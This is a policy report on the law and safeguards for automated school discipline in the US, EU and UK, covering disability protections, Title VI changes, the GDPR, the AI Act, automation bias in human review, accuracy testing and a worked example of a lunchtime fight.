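The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) limits how long a school can exclude a disabled pupil for behaviour that the disability caused. This limit applies when a school decides to remove the pupil for more than ten school days in a row, or for shorter periods that form a pattern and total more than ten days in a year.

Within ten school days of that decision, the parents and the relevant school staff must hold a "manifestation determination". They review the pupil's file, including teachers' observations and anything the parents provide. They then decide whether the disability caused the behaviour or had a direct and substantial relationship to it, and whether the behaviour was the direct result of the school's failure to provide the support in the pupil's education plan.

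If either answer is yes, the school must normally let the pupil return, and must assess the behaviour and plan how to address it. However, if the case involves weapons, drugs or serious injury, the school can move the pupil elsewhere for up to 45 school days, whatever caused the behaviour. If both answers are no, the school can punish the pupil like any other, but must keep providing an education.

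Conduct software could easily trigger this review without anyone noticing. If a boy with an impulse disorder gets a three-day suspension each time he reaches 15 points, and he reaches 15 four times in a year, he misses 12 days. The suspensions probably form a pattern too, because a school must consider, among other things, whether the behaviour was similar, and an escalating rule is triggered by repeated behaviour. Someone at the school has to add up the days and stop the fourth suspension from being handled like the first three.

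The review does not cover detentions or a first short suspension. It also depends on accurate records. If a school sends a boy home at noon without logging it, his record may never show ten days of removal. Children whose disability the school has not yet formally identified have the same protection only if staff had reason to know of the disability, for instance because a parent had written to express concern.

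### What changed in US civil rights law in 2026

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, its regulations also covered disparate impact, so a neutral policy with unequal effects could break the rules if the school had no good reason for it. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) held that private individuals could not sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

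In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Education removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The department argued that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation and in effect required "racial balancing". Kimberly Richey, who runs its civil rights office, said that "a child is so much more than a number in a data set". That is also a reasonable objection to conduct scores. The department did not invite public comment first, and members of Congress complained about this in August (McClellan (2026), in *McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights*).

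If an automatic detention rule fell mostly on pupils from one ethnic minority because they depended on an early bus, as in the example at the start of this report, the federal government could once have asked whether the school needed the rule. Now the department will look for intentional discrimination instead, and there is none if whoever set up the rule wasn't thinking about race.

On 18 August, Richey followed the new rule with a 20-page letter to schools about discipline. Under the letter, schools "must cease consideration of race" in discipline "absent truly extraordinary circumstances" (Walsh, 2026, *Education Department Tells Schools Race Can't Factor Into Student Discipline*). Data on racial disparities can still serve as evidence in a discrimination case. But according to the letter, the data "cannot substitute for the ultimate inquiry", which is whether the school discriminated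 on purpose (K-12 Dive).

The letter goes further, describing it as race discrimination for schools to "evaluate the racial outcomes of their discipline policies" and then make decisions because of those outcomes. By contrast, mandatory punishments are lawful if the school enforces them even-handedly and didn't adopt them because of race. Most conduct-point software closely fits that description.

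EducationCounsel (2026), a legal and policy consultancy, points out that a school may design its discipline rules to be fair to everyone, but the department considers it illegal to adopt the same rules to narrow a gap the school found in its racial data.

### Can a school still audit its software?

Probably, although the risk depends on what the school tests and what it does with the results.

Suppose a district sends a language model the same incident report under different names, and the model gives harsher penalties when the name sounds Black. The model is then treating pupils differently because of race, which the letter tells schools not to do. It would be strange for the department to object if a school found this and stopped using the model.

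Next, suppose the district compares false alarms by race and finds that its message scanner often mistakes African American English for anger. The district could replace the scanner because it makes too many mistakes, a reason that would apply whichever group they affected. But because the district found the problem by comparing races, an investigator could question its motive. The district would be sensible to record the error rates and its reason for the change.

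The riskiest case is a tool that seems accurate but leads to more suspensions for Black pupils. If the district raises the suspension threshold to shrink that gap, the change counts as discrimination under the letter, even though the new threshold applies to everyone.

A vendor that audits its own product before selling it faces less risk under Title VI. The law binds recipients of federal money, and selling to a school doesn't generally make a company a recipient.

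The letter isn't binding law. In a closing footnote quoted by EducationCounsel, the department acknowledges that the guidance "does not determine anyone's rights or obligations". Pudelski (2026), in *ED Issues New Discipline Guidance*, tells superintendents to treat it as the department's interpretation, not as an order to change their policies immediately. Courts may reject that interpretation. A federal judge struck down an earlier letter on race in schools, from February 2025, and the department eventually dropped its appeal. But a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department would keep enforcing Title VI the same way "with or without" that letter.

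Some schools also have a legal duty to do what the letter warns against. Washington State requires districts to break down their discipline data by race and use it "to identify and address disparities", according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026). IDEA requires states to check whether districts remove disabled pupils of some races from school significantly more than others, and to have the policies reviewed where they do. Because the letter can't repeal these statutes, a district lawyer would have to find a way to satisfy both the letter and the statutes.

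### What supporters and critics say

Supporters of the letter argue that the old approach made schools less safe. *Department of Education to No Longer Require School Discipline Policies That Discriminate* (O'Neil, 2026) cites a 2018 federal commission which found that schools had ignored or covered up misconduct to avoid racial disparities that might attract investigators. Carolyn Gorman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, told Walsh that pupils find it harder to understand the consequences of their behaviour when discipline depends on anything other than that behaviour.

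The incentive the commission described is real. Schools in Washington, DC, hid suspensions when officials were judging them by how many they reported. However, some of the department's other evidence is weak. The letter charts the number of firearms reported in schools, which fell to 283 in 2019–20 and rose to 718 in 2022–23, and attributes the changes to each administration's policies (Farrington (2026), in *Federal Guidance Bans Race-Based School Discipline*). But American schools closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so pupils had far fewer days to bring a gun that year.

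Critics argue that schools can't correct unfair treatment if they are afraid to look for it. In Michigan Public's *When is suspending students discrimination?* (2026), Catherine Lhamon, who ran the civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, said disparities will become invisible to everyone except the pupils they hurt. Former federal civil rights lawyers told K-12 Dive that intentional discrimination is much harder to investigate and prove.

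A gap in suspensions is often the first sign that something is wrong, though Richey is right that it doesn't prove discrimination, since behaviour and differences between schools also contribute to the gap. In 2018, during the first Trump administration, the same office reached an agreement with Wake County, North Carolina, after finding that Black pupils were more likely than similar white pupils to be suspended for a first offence. That comparison requires sorting the records by race.

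The department is also investigating two districts, in Milwaukee and in Fayetteville, Arkansas. It alleges that Fayetteville told teachers to take pupils' racial identities into account. Fayetteville's superintendent, John Mulford, said his team reviews discipline data but never discusses going "softer or harder" on any group. Other districts will probably watch to see whether the department accepts that distinction.

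### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises. Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that such a decision "should not concern a child". Recitals aren't binding, and European regulators have advised that this one is not an absolute ban, but that organisations should generally avoid using the exceptions for children.

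A school can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "confirm", because regulators expect that person to have the authority and information to change the result. The EU's highest court went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A conduct score that a deputy head nearly always follows might also count.

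The same court ruled in 2025 that people are entitled to a real explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. European pupils therefore have a clearer right than American pupils to learn how a vendor scored them.

It's less clear which school penalties are significant enough. A suspension probably is, and one lost conduct point almost certainly isn't, but a detention may or may not be.

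The UK inherited Article 22 but loosened it in February 2026. Organisations there can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

For schools in England, an older law, section 91 of the Education and Inspections Act 2006, may matter more. It makes a penalty such as a detention lawful only if a member of staff decided to impose it on the pupil. The penalty must also be reasonable, taking into account the pupil's age, any disability or special educational needs and, for an after-school detention, whether the parents can arrange the journey home.

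When Class Charts replaces a missed detention with a heavier one because nobody marked the register, it's hard to say which member of staff made that decision. The school could argue that the head made it by approving the rule, but the head didn't know which pupil it would affect or whether that pupil had a bus to catch. The courts do not seem to have settled this question, and a parent who challenged an automatic detention would have a serious argument.

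### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies both to companies that sell such systems and to schools that use them. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that looks for anger in a pupil's typed messages falls outside it.

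The Act distinguishes an emotion from an obvious expression or movement. Software may detect that someone is smiling or has raised their voice, but it may not infer that they are happy or angry. A bathroom sensor that reports shouting is probably legal, while one that reports that a pupil is angry needs the safety exception. The Commission reads that exception narrowly, as protecting life and health. A camera that grades pupils' attention from their faces, like the one in Hangzhou, would be illegal. But the guidelines allow exam software to track where a pupil is looking if it doesn't infer emotions.

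The Act also classes some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating what pupils have learned, choosing their level of education and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. Companies will have to test these systems, document them and make human oversight possible. People will be able to ask for an explanation of certain decisions. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

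That list covers exam proctoring but not everyday discipline. A system that watches corridors for fights or scores pupils' conduct isn't high-risk under the education heading, though it may be for another reason, such as using biometrics. The Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules people wrote, so most automatic detentions fall outside it.

### Washington's bill and the state laws that passed

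The most relevant American proposal was Washington's Senate Bill 5956. The state senate passed it by 35 votes to 13 in February 2026, and a House committee approved an amended version by ten votes to six, with two members making no recommendation, but the bill lapsed in March.

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026) defined an automated decision system as "any computational process" that makes or materially influences a decision about a pupil, which would have included fixed rules as well as machine learning. The bill would have prohibited using such a system as the "sole or determinative basis" for a disciplinary decision. It would also have prohibited schools from suspending a pupil, or referring one to the police, solely because of surveillance data that no person had independently investigated. The House version defined that investigation as a good-faith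 review in which a member of staff or a contractor assesses the data's reliability and records the reasons for the decision.

Schools would also have been barred from inferring emotions from biometric data or tracking pupils with facial recognition. They could have given the police information from surveillance software only if the law required it or serious physical harm was imminent.

The text had gaps, though. Its definition of a disciplinary decision covered suspension, expulsion, exclusion from class, activities or transport, and transfers to alternative schools, but not ordinary after-school detention. Its stated aim was to prohibit risk scores for individual pupils, but the operative clause only stopped a district from using software as the "sole or determinative basis" for generating one. A district could have argued that a score was allowed because an officer had contributed one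 rating to it.

Nobody testified against the bill at the House hearing. The Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, didn't oppose it but warned that a complete ban on facial recognition could stop schools from finding a missing child or spotting a barred adult. The association pointed to Colorado, where a recent law allows limited exceptions for schools.

New York has gone furthest in restricting facial recognition in schools. After a dispute over cameras in the Lockport school district, the state passed a moratorium in 2020, and in September 2023 its education commissioner banned public and private schools from buying or using the technology. Schools can still decide locally whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. Florida has barred its public schools from collecting pupils'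 biometric information since 2014. Neither state's rule would stop software from scanning a child's messages or adding up conduct points.

### Children's rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to ensure that school discipline respects a child's dignity. It also gives children the right to be heard in official proceedings that affect them. Every UN member state has ratified it except the United States, where much of the software discussed in this report is sold.

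In *General Comment No. 25* (2021), the committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child explains how the Convention applies to technology. It advises that digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or secret, and that children should be able to object to it, including at school. It also advises using the least intrusive method that works. Scanning every pupil's messages around the clock is hard to reconcile with that advice. The committee also warns that automated decisions can discriminate if they rely on biased or partial data, and records of office referrals are often biased or partial.

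General comments are influential interpretations of the Convention, but they don't bind governments as the Convention does, and a pupil usually can't enforce one in court. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, has even less legal force. In it, UNICEF asks governments and companies to protect children's privacy, prevent discrimination and make AI systems transparent and accountable, but doesn't explain how to apply these requirements to a decision such as giving a pupil detention.

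## Which safeguards should bind automated punishment of children?

Existing law gives a pupil some protection against suspension but very little against an automatic detention. Schools, districts and states will have to supply most of the safeguards for everyday penalties themselves. These safeguards require staff time or money, and some slow decisions down. A delay hardly matters for a detention, but it could matter a great deal if a pupil has a gun.

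### Separating emergencies from punishment

A school protects people from a danger that exists now, and punishes a pupil for something that has already happened. To tell the two apart, staff can ask whether they would still act if everyone were already safe. A teacher who pulls two fighting boys apart would have no reason to do so if they were safe. A deputy head who suspends one of them the next day would usually do it anyway, so the suspension is a punishment even if the school describes it as a safety measure in the letter home.

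Steps to protect children can rest on much weaker evidence than punishment can, because sending a supervisor to check on a false alarm does little harm. Hearings, appeals and strict standards of proof need to apply only to penalties. This mostly answers the objection that safeguards slow the response to real danger.

The objection is stronger when the response involves armed police. Daniel Young, founder of the security company Circadian Risk, told Carder that the average response time to an active shooter is under three minutes and that faster detection tends to limit the harm. The human review at Kenwood High School took about two minutes, which is long by that standard.

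However, at least 99% of Baltimore County's alerts didn't require the police, and automatic calls would have sent officers anyway. Any of those visits could have gone the way Taki Allen's did. Software therefore shouldn't contact the police by itself. While a trained reviewer checks the image, staff can take steps that are easy to undo, such as locking the outside doors. Anyone who sees a gun in person should call the police at once. Waiting for a reviewer could still lead to deaths if a camera detects a gunman before any person does, so a school that relies on cameras needs reviewers who can respond within seconds, including in the evening.

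Who gets the alert also matters. Carder reports that a district near Baltimore County uses the same software and has had no false alarm as serious as Kenwood's. The district's security official credits this to sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals, though he is judging his own programme.

### Uses to rule out

Some penalties would be wrong however accurate the software was. A school shouldn't punish a pupil because software inferred that they were angry, since being angry doesn't break a rule. This limit barely restricts the school, which can still punish the pupil for hitting someone. Anger can help show whether a shove was playful, but an adult can find that out by asking.

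Schools also should not punish misconduct that software only predicts. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to prohibit or strictly limit forward-looking risk scores that schools use to justify discipline or a police referral. Ray and Boitey go further and would stop schools from using academic and disciplinary records to generate any predictive risk scores. Taken literally, their proposal would also rule out dropout warnings like Wisconsin's, which schools used to decide whom to help.

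The narrower version seems better if schools can keep the two uses apart. A school that expects a boy to hurt someone and does nothing also fails his likely victim, and it could offer him a mentor without accusing him of anything. But Pasco County's sheriff also described his list as a way to offer mentoring. A school that keeps such scores should hide them from the staff who decide penalties and from the police.

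For everything else, schools need a limit on what software may do alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) suggests that an algorithm should have less influence the more a decision depends on individual circumstances, and less if it hasn't passed rigorous and open tests. By this standard, software could remind a pupil that their hall pass is about to run out. It could perhaps also stop a pupil from booking the games room until the next morning, as long as any teacher can reverse this. It shouldn't be able to stop a pupil from going to the bathroom, because that isn't a privilege.

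A detention would be above the ceiling, so features like the automatic upgrade in Class Charts would need an adult's approval. If a school gives 60 automatic detentions a week, reviewing each for five minutes would take staff five hours. Adults will probably also bring some of their biases back into the decision. A school can limit this by publishing a fixed maximum penalty for each offence, which adults can only reduce, and checking which children get reductions.

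Common Sense Media gives a different reason for keeping AI away from behaviour plans. A good plan draws on several sources of information over a long period, while an AI assistant usually sees only what a teacher types in. It adds that new teachers may lack the experience to spot a poor plan, and recommends tools with some "friction", meaning points where the teacher has to stop and evaluate the output. This advice is sensible for a formal plan that will shape how adults treat a child for months, but too strict for a teacher who just wants ideas for starting a conversation with a boy who throws food.

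### Proving that a tool works

Vendors' claims are a poor guide to how often a tool will be wrong in a particular school. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants districts to record who tested a product and whether the tester profits from its sale. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, proposes that any tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children should have to pass a bias test before it is eligible for a contract. The test would be built around the pupils whom earlier tools harmed. For an aggression detector, those pupils would include autistic pupils and girls with high voices.

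A useful test has to involve children in real corridors, but Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025), an opinion piece, asks why schools are piloting unproven surveillance tools before anyone has tested them elsewhere. For fight detection, a trial in which staff don't see the alerts mostly resolves this conflict, because no child faces consequences. Hiding alerts works less well for guns or suicide, since nobody should ignore a real alert for the sake of an experiment. Testers can use dummy weapons and invented messages instead.

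Schools should publish the share of the software's flags that were correct and the share of known cases it missed. The main objection is that these figures could help someone evade the system. Maryland has commissioned an evaluation of weapon detection across its 24 school districts, and the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) quotes the state law that keeps the information collected out of the public record. The final report was due by 1 December 2026. Withholding camera positions makes sense, but publishing the share of alerts that are false would not reveal how to bring in a knife undetected.

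The minimum precision should rise with the severity of the penalty. The table applies the earlier C / (B + C) rule to illustrative ratios.

| Action | Harm of a wrong penalty ÷ benefit of a right one | Minimum precision | Correct flags in a row needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.1 | 9% | 2 |
| Losing a privilege for a day | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Detention | 3 | 75% | 11 |
| Suspension | 10 | 91% | 32 |
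| Expulsion | 50 | 98% | 149 |

The last column shows how many flags a tester would have to check, without finding a mistake, to be 95% confident that precision is above the minimum. For suspension, one mistake raises the number from 32 to 51. The standard applies to the software's flags if it acts alone, or to the cases an adult confirms if an adult investigates first.

A small school may not have 51 fights in a year, so it couldn't produce this evidence alone. States could pool results from many schools, though they would learn less about each one. The Federation of American Scientists proposes state-level help with testing and an optional register of approved products. Many districts will need that help. CoSN found that relatively few districts ask vendors about things like evidence-based design, and that technology leaders most often name tight budgets as their biggest challenge.

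### Investigating before seeing the score

The most common safeguard is to have a person check the software's output. Green examined 41 policies that call for this kind of oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide it.

Recent experiments support him. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who saw AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, were about as accurate overall as those who didn't, but they needed less evidence before saying yes. In a school, that would mean more false accusations. Knowledge of the task didn't protect people from this shift. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw no AI suggestions.

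These results strengthen the case for hiding the software's label, score and suggested penalty until the adult has written down what happened. Until then, the flag would only tell the adult when and where to look. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often and took no longer overall.

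The radiologists who went first also agreed with the AI less when it was right, and they rarely changed their minds after seeing its answer. This is the main objection to the safeguard, because the AI was better than they were. The objection is less serious for punishment, where rejecting a correct flag usually means that a guilty pupil escapes a detention. These radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so a school could make a second opinion compulsory for suspensions.

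Writing down a view first won't help much if the adult isn't sure of it. In a small experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. A deputy head who has watched only a blurry clip would probably switch too, so she needs to talk to the people who were there.

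### The hearing, the appeal and the record

The child is usually the best source on why something happened, and a video clip may not show the reason. Children can defer to software findings presented as certain, so the adult should ask what happened before saying what the software found. A younger child may also need a trusted adult in the room. Some pupils will lie, and articulate pupils will explain themselves better than shy ones, but checking their accounts against witnesses and video reduces both problems.

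The school should then give its reasons in words the child understands. A nine-year-old who is told "You pushed Sam after he had walked away, and Mrs Lee saw it" can understand what he did wrong and what he could dispute, but he would learn little from "Your conduct score passed the threshold."

If a pupil appeals, the penalty should not start until the appeal is decided. Otherwise the pupil can win too late, as happened with the expulsion in Cobb County. But a young child may learn little from a detention two weeks after shoving someone, and some pupils would appeal just to delay the penalty. Deciding detention appeals within two days would largely solve both problems. More time may also improve the original decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts' final estimates gave almost as much weight to the AI's suggestion as to their own earlier judgment, and that the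 AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure.

Records should expire so that they don't count against a child for years after one bad term or end up with the police. US federal law doesn't require data minimisation, so a district has to set the limits in its contract with the vendor. It might delete flags within days if staff reject them, points for minor misbehaviour at the end of term, and records of serious cases after a year or two. Deleting everything quickly would hide a pattern of bullying. It would also make audits impossible, so the school should keep anonymous totals. Some records can't expire because state law requires schools to keep them.

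### Who answers for the system?

A named adult should answer for every penalty, but naming one without other safeguards can make things worse. Green warns that human oversight lets vendors and officials blame frontline staff. For example, after a facial recognition error led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although his department had chosen the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that naming a manager is pointless if the manager doesn't understand the system and can't change it.

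A school therefore needs to name two accountable people. The deputy head can answer for a particular detention, and the superintendent or another senior official who can switch the system off answers for buying it and leaving it on. After Kenwood, the district planned to add reminders about the software to its annual safety training, according to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. That may help, but Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

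The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed proposals for overseeing the system itself. Before activating a high-risk tool, a district would publish an assessment of its purpose, error rates and appeal process, with a two- or three-page summary for parents. It would then report errors, complaints and how often staff overruled the software every year, broken down by race and disability. An override rate near zero is a warning sign because staff may not be checking the software's decisions. In the United States, a district would need legal advice on how it uses the racial figures.

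After a serious failure, such as a false alarm that brings the police, the district would tell the families and the state within a set time, for example 48 to 72 hours. It would suspend the system if necessary, look for the cause and publish a summary. Districts might hide incidents, as schools in Washington, DC, hid suspensions. States can make this less likely by not ranking districts on how many incidents they report, and by letting families report them too.

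These safeguards can't work if the contract forbids them. The memo recommends clauses that let a district commission an independent audit, end the contract over a material failure or civil rights concern, and have its data deleted afterwards. Permission to use a tool would lapse after three years unless the district showed that the tool was accurate and useful. Vendors may raise their prices in response, and small companies could struggle with the paperwork, so the memo suggests that states give them templates and training.

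### A fight at lunch

In a survey reported by Education Week (2026), 25% of respondents said their schools or districts use AI cameras to detect threats or fights. *Si po përdoret IA-ja për sigurinë në shkollat e Shqipërisë* (Delia-Kaci) describes a system in 20 Albanian schools that can automatically alert the authorities to behaviour its programmers have defined as suspicious.

Suppose an English-speaking school wants such a camera for its canteen. It first runs a term's trial with the alerts hidden. The software flags 50 incidents, and reviewers decide that 20 are real fights, so its precision is 40%. Staff independently reported 16 fights, and the software flagged 12 of them, or 75%. If it flagged the same share of all fights, there were about 27 in total (20 ÷ 0.75), and it missed about seven. The true total is probably higher, because loud fights are easier for both staff and software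 to detect.

The school decides that this is good enough to send an adult to look, but not for any penalty above a reminder. A careful reviewer who confirms 90% of real fights and 10% of false alarms would raise the precision to 86%, but this only shows that a fight took place. If one of the two boys was defending himself in a quarter of real fights, only 75% of the boys in confirmed cases did something wrong. That barely reaches the illustrative minimum for a detention and falls well short of the one for a suspension, so the clip isn't enough to decide the punishment.

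The software flags two boys, Leo and Adam. The canteen supervisor gets a radio alert about a possible fight by the north tables, without names, a score or an emotion. She walks over, finds the boys hitting each other and separates them. Neither boy has a weapon or is seriously hurt, so nobody calls the police. If they had been dancing, she would have walked away and marked the alert as false.

That afternoon, the deputy head watches the video from the minute before and the minute after the flag, speaks to the supervisor and writes down her conclusion that Leo threw the first punch. She then asks each boy separately for his account before describing the video. Leo says Adam has taken his lunch every day for a week, and two classmates confirm it. She opens the software's report last. It labels Leo the aggressor and suggests a suspension. The label is accurate about who struck first, but the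 software had no information about the stolen lunches.

She gives Leo one lunchtime detention for the punch and Adam two for the thefts, and tells each of them why. Adam's father appeals, so another senior member of staff reviews the case within two days, and Adam's detentions don't start until the review is finished. Meanwhile, the boys eat at separate tables, which protects Leo and doesn't count as a penalty. If either boy had a disability that might explain his behaviour, she would consider that before choosing a penalty.

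The school deletes the clip after the appeal, and the detentions disappear from the boys' records at the end of the year. An auditor later includes the case in a random sample and checks whether the deputy head wrote her account before opening the report.

All this might take an hour of staff time per fight, compared with almost none for an automatic suspension. At 27 fights a term, that is roughly two hours a week. A school that handled fights properly before it had the camera would already be spending most of that time. The rest goes on fights that staff would otherwise have missed, which the school bought the camera to find.

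### Ban these uses or regulate them?

Many campaigners think schools should not have these systems at all. In March 2024, CLASP (2024), an American anti-poverty organisation, joined dozens of civil rights groups in asking for a ban on all federal funding for school surveillance that uses AI for predictive policing and similar purposes. In April 2026, Twin Cities Innovation Alliance and the groups' coalition, the NOTICE Coalition (2026), objected to a Minnesota bill that would fund AI surveillance in schools. Campbell and Okoh (2026), in *Sound the Alarm*, call the technology a digital version of the school-to-prison pipeline.

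They have several good arguments. Green points out that even perfect human oversight can make an unjust system look respectable and make it harder for critics to argue that the school shouldn't have it. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, argues that surveillance takes money from measures such as counsellors and restorative justice coordinators, according to The Emancipator (2026). And a district that can't afford to test its software may adopt a long list of safeguards but carry out few of them.

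The Federation of American Scientists would set conditions on buying and using the tools, rather than ban them or leave them unregulated. Regulation lets schools keep tools that work, such as the weapon detection that, according to Carder, has found at least six guns in Nashville's schools. A ban also wouldn't make discipline fair, because it would return every decision to adults, who have often been biased.

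The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Federation's list of uses to prohibit or strictly limit includes facial recognition and software that labels objects as weapons, so it would cover Nashville's system. For weapon detection, strict limits seem better than a ban, because its purpose is protection and a trained person can check the image.

Much of the current campaign against AI in schools is aimed at products other than disciplinary systems. NYC Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* bars pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI themselves. The rule as written doesn't cover cameras, message scanners or digital hall passes. Reforms that suit teaching software may not suit surveillance. ExcelinEd's *Preparing Our Schools* proposes state-run trials that parents can opt out of, but a child who eats in the canteen can't avoid a camera there.

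The disagreement depends partly on whether schools would follow the rules. If they would, it makes sense to ban penalties for inferred emotions and predicted misconduct, ban automatic calls to the police, and regulate the rest. If a district can't show that it has the staff to investigate flags and hear appeals, the campaigners are right in practice, and the district shouldn't use the software for discipline. The burden of proof should fall on the district, because a wrongly penalized child can do little to show that the whole system is failing.
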